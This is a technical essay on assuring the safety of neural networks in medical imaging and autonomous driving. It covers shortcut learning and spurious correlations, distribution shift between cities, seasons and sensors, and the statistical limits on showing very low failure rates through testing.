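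At a third hospital system, in Indiana, the AUC of the pooled network fell to 0.815. Only 39 images there showed pneumonia, so the 95% interval is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885, but all of it is below the pooled result. Zech and colleagues then resampled the training data to change only the rate of pneumonia at each institution. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When they differed roughly tenfold, its score on its own test set rose, but its score in Indiana did not.

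Many developers of early datasets for detecting COVID-19 took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and all the others from another. This confounded source and label almost completely, so any difference between the sources predicted the label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset, with positive images from scientific papers and websites and negative ones from the NIH. They report that a network trained on it lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

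One shortcut was the laterality marker, the text that labels the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Almost none of 1,000 random patch swaps had as large an effect. They also trained a network on positive and negative images from the same Spanish region, and it too did well on its own test data and poorly elsewhere.

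A network that relies on a shortcut can fail on the cases that matter most. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network that had an AUC of 0.87 for this condition. In their test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases already had a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, which are the untreated patients whose lives may be in danger.

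*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) gives more direct evidence that networks use the drain itself. In two datasets, confidence in a pneumothorax was consistently higher for images with drains, including images of patients without the condition.

### Cases from driving

Fewer cases have been published outside medicine. Those in driving come mostly from research models and public benchmarks rather than accident investigations. Well-documented cases in aviation and rail are rarer still.

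MonoDepth is a neural network that estimates distance from a single camera image. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, pasted cars into KITTI street scenes. The estimated distance stayed the same when they changed only a car's size, but changed roughly as it should when they changed only how high in the image the car met the road.

That cue works on a flat road with a fixed camera, but hard braking tips the camera forward. MonoDepth corrected for only about 60–70% of such tilts. By a rough calculation, a one-degree tilt of a camera 1.3 metres above the road would make a car 30 metres away seem about 34 metres away. MonoDepth also failed to detect a fridge and a dog that van Dijk and de Croon pasted onto the road, until they added a dark shadow underneath, like the one under nearly every car in KITTI. They tested only one network, trained on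 one dataset.

Other networks depend on cars to recognise pavement. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) tested a network that assigns a class to every pixel. The overlap between the predicted and true pavement was 0.67 in images with a car and 0.40 in those without. Images without cars might be harder for other reasons, so Shetty and colleagues also erased cars from individual images. In one example, the network then labelled part of the road as pavement. Vehicle detection can also depend on the road. In a simulated scene in *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024), a detector found three of four vehicles, but only one after the researchers masked the road.

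A driving benchmark can reward shortcuts. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, studied a planner, a network that chooses the car's path. They replaced its camera input with stored features from earlier drives at the same place, so it had no view of current traffic or the state of the traffic lights. It scored 91.1 on the NAVSIM benchmark, compared with 93.7 for the original camera-based planner.

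The modified planner still received the car's initial speed and acceleration, so if the car was already braking for a red light, the planner could keep braking for the four seconds of the test. It also drove more cautiously. A high NAVSIM score is therefore weak evidence that a planner responds to traffic, although this result does not show that the original planner ignores it. Scores fell much further on Bench2Drive, which has longer routes and updates the camera images as the car moves. An older test on nuScenes was even weaker than NAVSIM. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites a study in which removing the perception input left planners' nuScenes scores almost unchanged.

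### Ways to find a shortcut

Testing at a new site can expose shortcuts that work only at the old one, but some shortcuts work at both. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either is correlated with the disease at both the old and new sites, the network can still score well by relying on that correlation rather than on signs of the disease.

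A more direct method is to measure error by group. Developers score the network separately on each combination of label and suspected clue, as in the table of pedestrians and crossings. This requires a record of the clue for every test image and enough images in the rare groups. Delzer and Bender's validation sets often had only two images in a rare group, so the group's accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Something other than the clue can also cause a gap between groups. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that groups of patients may differ in which conditions they have, and controls for this by sampling the same mix of conditions and labels from each group.

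With counterfactual edits, developers change the suspected clue and keep the object the same. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) put objects from everyday photographs onto new natural backgrounds and tested five detectors. The number of missed objects rose by between 90% and 227%, while false detections fell by between 33% and 61%. Average precision fell much less, to between 78% and 93% of its original level. A safety case that reported only average precision would hide most of the increase in misses. Editing can introduce artefacts, such as unnatural edges, but Zlotnikov and colleagues found a similar dependence on background in unedited photographs. The main limitation of counterfactual edits is that someone has to choose which clue to edit.

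Saliency maps are meant to remove that limitation by highlighting the parts of an image that most affect the output. DeGrave and colleagues used them to find the laterality markers, then confirmed the finding by swapping markers. But Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to depend on planted clues and found that saliency maps and two other kinds of explanation were ineffective when the user did not know what to look for, especially if the clue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency methods also wrongly suggested that some sound networks relied on a false clue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations can reveal unknown clues, so the question remains open. In a safety case, saliency maps are best used to identify possible spurious correlations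 for further testing.

Automatic slice discovery searches for groups of images with unusually many errors, usually by clustering the network's internal features. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the pneumothorax cases. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, so someone examining the clusters could have noticed the drains. The same method failed to separate the known subgroups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

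Slice discovery, like feature-space coverage, cannot separate images that the network represents similarly. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training encourages networks to discard irrelevant variation, which can include differences in image quality that cause errors.

Delzer and Bender tested a related method, SpRAy, which clusters maps of what the network relied on in each image. They could not get usable groups for four of their nine datasets, even though they knew which correlation they were looking for. SpRAy worked reliably only for the simplest clue, background brightness. On the tissue slides, it once missed the colour cast and picked out a black bar that appeared in a few images. The bar was a real correlation that they had not planned, so the method can find a new correlation while missing the larger problem.

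Most evaluations also make the task easier than it is in practice. *CB-SLICE* (2026) scores methods by how well they recover groups known in advance. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) plants failures and keeps only models with an accuracy gap of at least 10%, which is far larger than many safety targets allow. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that existing benchmarks mainly cover image classification, so they give little evidence about detectors that must find several objects in one scene.

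Developers can also examine the network's internal features. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* for a network that locates the corners of a runway. They argue that it is hard to tell from test data alone whether a network uses a sound method or a spurious one. They split the network's features into 512 components and compared these across images from two simulators and two satellite sources. They classed components that behaved the same way in all four sources, such as those for runway edges, as content, and the rest, such as those for haze or colour, as style. The output layer put almost all of its weight on content. However, a false clue common to all four sources, such as a service road beside most runways, would also count as content.

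### Remedies with and without known groups

If developers know which clue is false, they can collect more examples of the combinations that break the correlation. In the crossing example, adding 4,500 pedestrians away from crossings and 4,500 empty crossings would make all four groups equal, and a crossing would no longer predict whether a pedestrian is present. Fewer might be enough.

Reweighting the existing exceptions has the same weakness as reweighting rare classes, because the network may already have memorised them. Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer of their networks on equal numbers of images from each group. When each group had only eight images, the networks usually classified these images correctly before retraining, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. Reweighting also cannot fill an empty group. The early COVID-19 datasets, for example, had no negative images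 from the source that supplied the positive ones.

Group-robust training, often called Group DRO, reduces the highest average loss in any group instead of the average loss over all images. It needs a group label for each image, which developers can only provide if they know the clue or have discovered the groups another way. Delzer and Bender compared Group DRO using the true groups with Group DRO using groups found by SpRAy.

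They also tested counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which needs no group labels. A generative model alters each image until the network's prediction changes. An expert then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it has not, the altered image goes into the training data with its original label. In the experiments, a network trained on balanced data replaced the expert. The table shows worst-group accuracy for the five datasets where SpRAy found usable groups.

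| Task and false clue | No remedy | Group DRO, true groups | Group DRO, discovered groups | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square's brightness; background, two rare groups | 1.8% | 50.3% | 49.0% | 88.3% |
| Square's brightness; background, one rare group | 12.0% | 58.8% | 56.0% | 78.0% |
| Smiling; watermark | 7.3% | 4.8% | 40.8% | 51.2% |
| Cancer in tissue slides; colour cast | 42.1% | 75.6% | 38.6% | 36.2% |
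| Growth of follicles; follicle size | 48.1% | 66.7% | 59.3% | 66.7% |

Group DRO usually helped a lot with true groups. With discovered groups, it kept most of the benefit for the simplest clue, but on the tissue slides it left the worst group slightly worse off than no remedy did. Oddly, it did worse with true groups than with discovered ones on smiling faces, probably because Delzer and Bender used tiny validation sets to choose between models. CFKD did best overall but made the tissue network worse, and its results depend on a judge who is not misled by the false clue. None of the remedies in the table brought the worst group to 90%.

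Results can look better on standard benchmarks such as Waterbirds, where the background is the one prominent spurious clue. *UNBOX* (2026) reports 88.6% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group after discovering the groups and applying group-robust training. But on synthetic images of four kinds of vehicle in four environments, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) found that most standard remedies failed almost completely. Training on images with swapped backgrounds worked better, and improved further when the researchers supplied exact outlines of the vehicles.

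Background swapping does not need a group label for each image, but it assumes the false clue is in the background, so it would not remove a clue that covers the whole image, such as a colour cast. Shetty and colleagues similarly trained classifiers on images from which they had erased objects. By their strictest measure, context outweighed the object in 34% of cases in the original classifier. Their best version reduced this to 25% without lowering accuracy on ordinary images.

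### A list of tested suspicions

A safety case can list the correlations that the developers suspected, with the test and result for each. For the stop-sign detector, the list might begin like this:

| Suspected clue | How it could enter the data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Line painted across the road | Most stop signs are beside one | Erase the line, and film signs where it has worn away |
| Traces of artificial rain | Developers added rain mostly to images of rare signs | Add it equally to all classes, and test in real rain |
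| Recording vehicle | One vehicle filmed most of the stop signs | Compare miss rates between vehicles on the same roads |
| Position in the image | The collection contains mostly flat, straight roads | Shift the image, and film signs on hills and bends |

Each test needs a pass mark. Suppose developers take a random sample of 299 independent images in which the detector finds the stop sign, and erase the painted line from each. If the detector still finds every sign, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such detections depend on the line. That bound applies to edited images, so developers should check it against images of real signs without lines.

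Developers can also check a dataset for specific shortcuts before they train the final model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one kind of clue. If one of these networks can separate positive from negative images, its clue predicts the label. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection, but not in three others that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain shortcuts that none of the networks was built to detect.

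The developers can claim that they looked for plausible correlations, that the detector passed the stated tests, and that they corrected the failures, but not that no other shortcut exists, because none of these methods searches every feature that a network could use. A reviewer can still judge whether the search was serious. For example, the reviewer can ask whether people outside the development team suggested correlations to check, and can secretly plant a clue in a copy of the data to see whether the team's methods find it.

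Developers may decide to accept a correlation. A shuttle on a fixed route might recognise its stops partly by the buildings behind them, which is reasonable while the buildings remain. The developers should then list this dependence in the safety case as a condition of use and name who will check that it still holds, since a new building could invalidate the test results even if the shuttle hasn't changed.

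## Changes of place, season and sensor

When developers train a network on recordings from one city, season or camera and run it in another, the setting changes much more than when a new building goes up beside a shuttle's route. Their data may be complete, balanced and accurately labelled for the first setting but have little relevance to the second. Engineers call this kind of difference distribution shift.

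### Inputs, frequencies and meanings

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define several kinds of shift, distinguished by which probability changes. In the table, x is the input and y is the correct output.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Road example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x), how often each input occurs | p(y given x) | A network trained on daytime images runs at night |
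| Label shift | p(y), how often each class occurs | p(x given y) | The car moves to a city with ten times as many cyclists |
| Concept shift | p(y given x), the right output for an input | p(x) | A sign showing "50" means km/h in Germany and mph in Britain |

Label shift can raise a detector's overall failure rate even if its failure rate on each class stays the same. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians and 10% of cyclists. It misses 1.2% of people overall where 2% of them are cyclists, and 2.8% where 20% are. Developers can predict this rise by reweighting their old results if they have tested the detector on enough cyclists.

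Covariate shift usually requires new images, because reweighting cannot add night scenes to a dataset that has none. Concept shift requires new labels or new rules. For example, Hawkins's road-sign use case has German images. A class called "50 km/h" would be wrong in Britain, where speed limits are in miles per hour, but a class called "limit 50" would still be correct if the car's software supplied the unit. Unlabelled British images would not help find this mistake, because the signs look almost the same.

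In practice, a move often combines all three changes. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads and imported to the United Kingdom, where the vehicles, weather and road layout all differ.

### German cars and American cars

The best-known study of a change of country dates from 2020. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, trained a detector on laser-scanner data from KITTI, which covers clear days around Karlsruhe, and tested it on Waymo's data from Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View. The detector draws three-dimensional boxes around cars, and the required overlap with the labelled box is 0.7. These are the results for unobstructed cars within 30 metres:

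| Detector tested on Waymo's data | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Trained on KITTI | 11.9% |
| Trained on KITTI, then on KITTI scenes with cars resized to the American average | 53.3% |
| Trained on KITTI, then on ten labelled American scenes | 70.9% |
| Trained on KITTI, with the true size substituted for each detected car | 77.1% |
| Trained on Waymo's data | 85.3% |

The detector found most of the American cars but gave them boxes of the wrong size. Germany's best-selling car was the Volkswagen Golf, about 4 metres long, and America's was the Ford F-Series pickup, about 5 metres long. A laser scanner measures only the near side of a car, so the detector has to estimate the rest from the cars in its training data.

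Average precision does not show how dangerous this error is. A box that is a metre too short does little harm to a car following behind if the detector places the rear bumper correctly, but if it places the centre correctly instead, the bumper appears half a metre farther away than it is. A safety case would need the distance errors as well as average precision. The two datasets also came from different laser scanners, so the country was not the only thing that changed.

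### Boston and Singapore

Much of the recent evidence comes from comparing Boston with Singapore, because two large public datasets cover both cities. The cities differ in climate and road layout, and Singapore drives on the left. The results may therefore exaggerate the effect of moving a fleet between two American cities.

In *CityGen*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the Singapore part of nuScenes and tested them on the Boston part. Average precision for detecting objects was 10.2%, compared with 16.5% for a network trained on both cities. For a network that labels the area around the car as seen from above, the overlap with the true labels was 43.5%, compared with 76.0% for one trained on both cities. But the networks trained on both cities had more than twice as much data, and some of the gap in overlap may arise because the network memorized Boston's streets, the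 leak that Lilja and colleagues found in nuScenes.

Planning also gets worse in a new city. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), a planner trained only on Boston data chose paths that were on average 0.61 metres from the human driver's in Boston, and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. Its collision rate was 0.01% in Boston, 0.10% in Queenstown and 0.51% in Holland Village. Rates this low may reflect only a few collisions, but the fivefold difference between the two Singapore districts suggests that the relevance of data sometimes needs to be argued for areas smaller than a whole city.

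Researchers can use simulation to study driving habits without changing the sensor input. Zilin Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, gave simulated cars exact information about nearby vehicles and roads. A driving policy trained on human driving in Boston reached its goal in 42% of Singapore scenarios, left the road in 36% and collided in about 4%. In one Boston scenario, cars using a policy trained in Singapore kept to the left, and two of them met head-on.

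A policy trained the same way on Singapore data succeeded in only 55% of the Singapore scenarios, so the change of city does not explain most of the Boston policy's failures there. Letting copies of the Boston policy practice driving against each other on Singapore's maps helped more than training on local recordings, raising success to between 87% and 94%. The same kind of practice on Boston's roads helped much less, which suggests that the shape of the roads accounts for much of the difference between the cities. The researchers acknowledge that the maps do not capture local courtesies and habits.

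*ScenePilot-4K* (2026) reports a similar contrast for vision-language models trained on data from countries that drive on the right and tested on data from countries that drive on the left. The models' scene descriptions held up fairly well, but their motion planning did not. A relevance argument for the perception software therefore does not apply to the planner, even if both learned from the same recordings.

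### Signs from an unseen region

Collecting training images from many places can make a network much less sensitive to place. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled more than a million images of signs in 454 classes from around the world. They tested networks on nine regional sets, each time leaving every image from that region out of training, and on a tenth, worldwide set, leaving out that dataset's own images. The standard network ResNet50 averaged 89.0% on the ten sets, compared with 92.6% on an ordinary test set. OpenAI's pretrained model CLIP averaged 93.5% on the ten, compared with 95.3% on the ordinary set.

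ResNet50's error rate rose by about half, from 7.4% to 11.0%. It also varied by region, from about 5% on Belgian signs to 15% on Polish and Slovenian ones. Different test images account for an unknown part of this. CLIP's advantage may partly reflect leakage, since its pretraining images probably included signs from the held-out regions. Every image was already cropped to the sign, so the test did not measure whether a network would find the sign in a street scene.

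A developer can also collect data in every country where the car will drive. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector built on more than 2,500 hours of Qualcomm's recordings from over 60 countries. The detector missed 0.49% of objects across 221,068 test sequences. That average can hide a higher miss rate in a country with few recordings, and it is not an estimate of the miss rate in a country where Qualcomm made no recordings.

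### Fog, rain, snow and night

Many studies of weather use ACDC, a collection of 4,006 Swiss road images divided almost equally between fog, rain, snow and night. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) used these images to test a network trained to label every pixel in Cityscapes, a collection of clear daytime scenes. Its labels overlapped with the true labels by 38.0% on average. The city and camera also changed, so this result does not isolate the effect of weather.

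Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) come closer to isolating the effect of weather in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*. They started with a network already trained on ACDC's clear-weather images, then added either artificial or real images of bad conditions. The table gives the average overlap.

| Test images | Clear images only | Artificial bad conditions added | Real bad conditions added |
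|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.6% | 81.7% | 78.8% |
| Fog | 83.5% | 83.4% | 85.5% |
| Rain | 78.7% | 79.0% | 82.4% |
| Snow | 77.0% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Night | 57.8% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Night is by far the hardest condition, and real night images closed only a fifth of the gap to clear daylight. *LiDSeg* (2026) found the same ordering with a smaller network, which scored at most 56.0% at night even after training on all four conditions. Artificial images gave more than half the benefit of real ones at night but less than a fifth in snow, perhaps because snow changes the shape of the road's edges as well as the colours.

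The network scored higher in fog than in clear weather, probably because the foggy scenes were simpler. Sakaridis and colleagues also mounted the camera in front of the windscreen for clear and night recordings but behind it for fog, rain and snow. They kept only stretches where the condition was intense, and they recorded one condition at a time, so ACDC has no rain at night. A developer could not use these figures to estimate performance in drizzle or on a wet, dark road.

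Darkness can affect some parts of a system more than others. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a sign detector running on in-vehicle hardware had an average precision of 56.6% on an unlit rural road, while the network that classified the detected signs still did well. Collecting more close-up images of signs at night would therefore have addressed the classifier instead of the detector. The result comes from a single video, in which only 13% of frames contained a sign.

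A full year of recording covers each season only once. If a certain kind of ice storm occurs in one winter out of five, a one-year collection has an 80% chance of missing it. Developers would need 14 winters for a 95% chance of recording at least one. Sending out more cars in the same winter would not help, because they would all record the same weather. Recording in several climates would help, but then the developers must argue that roads in those places are similar enough.

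A year of filming can also confound season with another factor, such as location. If the fleet films one city in summer and another in winter, nobody can separate the effect of snow from that of the streets. New vehicles, signs and road markings will also appear after the collection ends.

### Cameras and laser scanners

A new vehicle model can change the data even when the world stays the same. For example, camera height can matter because the network that van Dijk and de Croon tested judged distance by where a car met the road in the image. Suppose such a network learns from a van with its camera 2 metres above the road, then runs on a car with its camera at 1.3 metres. It would judge a pedestrian 30 metres ahead to be about 46 metres away (30 × 2 ÷ 1.3). Moving the network from the car to the van would make distances look too short and cause needless braking.

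Changing the lens also changes how large objects appear in the image. At 80 metres, the 75-centimetre stop sign is about 14 pixels wide through a 65-degree lens, but would be about 5 pixels wide through a 120-degree lens with the same resolution. A software update can also change exposure and colour processing, which the safety team may not notice because no part has been replaced.

A laser scanner's number of beams determines how many points fall on an object. If 64 beams are evenly spaced over 28 degrees, they are about 39 centimetres apart at 50 metres, and three or four hit a car 1.5 metres tall. With 32 beams over the same angle, only one or two do.

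Measurements suggest that a sparse scanner does more harm in operation than in training. In 2020, Wang and colleagues trained a detector on nuScenes, which was recorded with a 32-beam scanner, and tested it on cars 30 to 50 metres away. Its average precision in bird's-eye view was 17.1% on nuScenes and 69.4% on Waymo's data, which has about ten times as many points per car. The datasets also differ in their streets, cars and weather, so this comparison does not isolate the scanner's effect.

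A controlled test would mount the old and new sensors on one vehicle and score the network on both recordings of the same objects. Developers can also imitate a weaker sensor by removing lidar beams or shrinking images in a stronger sensor's recordings. They cannot do the reverse, because the old sensor never captured the extra detail. After a hardware upgrade, the network may therefore work better on average, but the old data provide no evidence about how it handles the added detail.

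### Arguing that the data are relevant

The easiest evidence to gather is a comparison of metadata such as country, road type, month, hour, weather, camera model, mounting height and software version. It can show that a collection has no winter recordings or was recorded through a different lens. But it covers only what someone thought to record. For example, comparing KITTI with Waymo's data by weather and time of day would not have revealed the difference in car length.

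Distance on a map is a poor measure of how similar two places are. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, points out that downtown Phoenix may have more in common with downtown Austin than with its own suburbs. Jang trained a small network to measure the similarity of neighbourhoods from their roads, land use, population and crash records. The network learned to treat neighbourhoods as similar if human drivers had similar claim rates there, but such neighbourhoods may not be similarly difficult for a perception network. Jang also calculates that a fleet would have to operate in about twelve cities before anyone could detect any advantage of this method over simpler ones, and the study had data from only four.

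Developers can instead measure the distance between the datasets themselves. Let P and Q be the distributions of inputs and their right labels in the old and new settings. The total variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. "The network is wrong" is one such event, so

error rate in the new setting ≤ error rate in the old setting + d

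This guarantee is hard to use. It applies to inputs and labels together, so developers who compare only images must also assume that the same image has the same correct label in both settings. The sign showing "50" breaks that assumption. Even a small distance allows an increase in error that is large by safety standards. With d = 0.01, an error rate of 0.01% could rise to 1.01%.

Developers also cannot measure d directly for images, but they can find a lower bound by training a classifier to tell which dataset an image came from. If the classifier is right for a fraction a of new images, half from each dataset, then d is at least 2a − 1, so an accuracy of 60% means d is at least 0.2. An accuracy of 50% does little to show that d is small, because a better classifier might find a difference. Comparing a network's features can also miss differences, as feature-space coverage can.

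A large distance can also be harmless. The detector trained on nuScenes did better on Waymo's very different data than on nuScenes itself. Distances are therefore most useful for choosing where to look for problems, for example by ranking candidate cities for a test drive.

Developers need labelled data from the new setting to measure the failure rate there. A small sample can expose a collapse in performance like the one between Germany and America. If the detector handles 59 independent encounters without a failure, developers can say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 5% of such encounters. That limit is far above a target of 1 in 10,000. Developers also can't use a sample from one week in June to support a claim about the failure rate in December.

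Out-of-distribution detection looks for individual inputs that are unlike the training data. Some methods use the network's own confidence. Others train a second network to reconstruct familiar images and flag those it reconstructs badly. Hodge and colleagues connect these methods to the four data properties. Developers can improve completeness by generating examples near the edge of the ODD to fill gaps. They can check relevance by searching the training data for images from outside the ODD, and accuracy by searching for suspicious labels. They can check balance largely by counting.

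The share of flagged images from a test drive is evidence of relevance only to the extent that the method detects novelties nobody has seen. Suppose it flags 5% of familiar images and 80% of unfamiliar ones. If it flags 8% of images in a new city, about 4% of the images there are unfamiliar. But if it flags only 40% of the unfamiliar images in that city, the true share is about 9%. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison in which no method of scoring a network's outputs was best across all datasets and networks, and another in which wrong training labels clearly reduced the performance of 20 methods. These methods also miss concept shift, because a road where traffic keeps to the other side may look entirely familiar.

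### Narrow the domain, collect again or adapt

Narrowing the ODD is the quickest response when a weakness has a clear boundary. Developers could exclude night driving, for example, if the car can reliably tell when it is too dark. They can also name the camera model, mounting height and image-processing version in the safety case, so that a change to any of them prompts a new check.

Collecting new data is better when the new setting contains things missing from the old data. In Shapiro and colleagues' results, real images helped much more than artificial ones in snow. At night, even real images left a large gap, so developers might need another sensor or headlights that reach farther.

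Adaptation needs the least new data, but often recovers only part of the lost performance. Qian and colleagues generated Boston-style images from Singapore scenes and closed 46% of the gap in detection and 23% in labelling the area around the car. *RoCA* (2025) reports that planners adapted to a new city without paths recorded from human drivers did better on turns than planners simply fine-tuned on such paths.

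Some methods keep adjusting the network while the car drives. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, this cut the collision rate in Singapore's One-North district from 0.45% to 0.25%, still 25 times the rate in Boston. Adapting the network this way complicates the safety case, because the network on the road is no longer the one the verification team tested. The team would have to limit how far the network can change or test the whole adaptation procedure.

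Any network adapted to a new setting needs fresh verification data from that setting. If the fleet will run the same software in both places, the network also needs a new test in the old setting. The problem with car sizes occurs in both directions of transfer. A detector trained on Waymo's data scored 13.1% on KITTI, compared with 82.5% for one trained on KITTI.

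## What failure rates a finite test set can support

The amount of fresh verification data developers need for each new setting depends mainly on the failure rate they want to claim. A few hundred encounters can support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, but nobody could run a test long enough to support the limits that aviation sets for critical systems.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a detector fails in any one encounter with probability p, and the encounters are independent. The probability that it gets through n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A test without failures supports the claim that the failure probability is below p, with confidence 1 − α, if

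(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(α)/ln(1 − p), which for small p is close to −ln(α)/p. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so developers need about 3/p encounters. For 99% confidence, they need about 4.6/p.

To allow k failures in the test, developers increase n until the probabilities of 0, 1, …, k failures add up to at most α. The table gives the results for 95% confidence.

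| Limit to support | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of encounters | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1 in 10,000 encounters | about 30,000 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3.0 billion hours (342,000 years) | 4.7 billion hours | 6.3 billion hours |

A test that allows no failures is the shortest, but it rejects many good detectors. A detector whose true failure rate is a tenth of the limit still has a 26% chance of failing at least once. If the developers plan the longer test that allows two failures, the chance of rejecting this detector falls to about 3%.

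Testers have to choose how many encounters to run and how many failures to allow before they start. Suppose they plan to run 59 encounters and allow no failures, but if they see one, they extend the test to 93 and allow that one. A detector that fails 5% of the time would then have about a 7.5% chance of passing, which is more than the 5% they meant to allow.

The confidence level describes the test procedure. A detector with a failure rate exactly at the limit would pass at most 5% of the time. The probability that a detector that has passed is below the limit also depends on what the developers knew beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

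A test with no failures can also seem like stronger evidence than it is. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports that a monitor that watches a neural network for errors raised no false alarms in 100 trials. The paper gives a 95% interval of 0 to 3.6% for the false alarm rate and calls this strong evidence of reliability, but a rate of 3.6% would mean a false alarm about once in every 28 trials. (The interval is two-sided, so its upper end is slightly above the 3.0% from the zero-failure bound.)

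### From encounters to miles

ISO 21448 applies the same calculation to test driving:

distance = −ln(α) ÷ acceptable rate

Betschinske and colleagues explain the standard's example, an emergency braking system that might brake when nothing is ahead. The acceptable rate of needless braking is based on how often human drivers have rear-end collisions. If that were once every million kilometres, the car would have to drive about 3 million kilometres without braking needlessly. If it brakes needlessly before then, it fails the test, and the developers may have to change the system and start again, depending on how severe the error is. In the standard's formula, α stands for the confidence, so readers who copy numbers between sources need to check what α means in each.

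The test distances needed are much longer when the outcome is a death. In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

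That is the best case, because it assumes that the fleet kills nobody. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. At the reported rate of 77 per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 3.9 million miles without an injury. Large fleets already in service can cover hundreds of millions of miles, but their record comes too late to inform the decision to release the first car.

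### Why 10⁻⁹ is out of reach

Civil airliners have one of the strictest targets, fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that this target is not excessive. If a critical system only just met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. They asked whether anyone could show, before a system entered service, that its software met the target.

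Testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that safety-critical systems need. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for someone with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of testing without failure. Testing many copies at once still takes too long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates that if a system has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure. An earlier version, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), also limits the risks of accepting a bad system and rejecting a good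 one, and the test then takes 342 years.

Developers using a reliability growth model fix each fault as it appears and use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict how reliable the program is after the latest fix. In data Littlewood and Strigini give from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. Nearly twelve times as much testing made the program less than four times as reliable, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only further testing can show that it has not.

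Butler and Finelli extrapolated such a model for six experimental programs. For one program, the model predicted that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of real-time testing, even if the model remained accurate at failure rates far below any the experiment had measured.

A good development process gives some confidence, but much less than a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ requires. If a process has produced n successful systems and no unsuccessful ones, and we know nothing else about it, the probability that the next system will succeed is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has an 8% chance of missing its target. "Success" here means meeting the very high target, and developers rarely have evidence that even their earlier systems met it. Littlewood and Strigini find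 that combining a good process with a long test supports a somewhat stronger claim, but not one stronger by several orders of magnitude.

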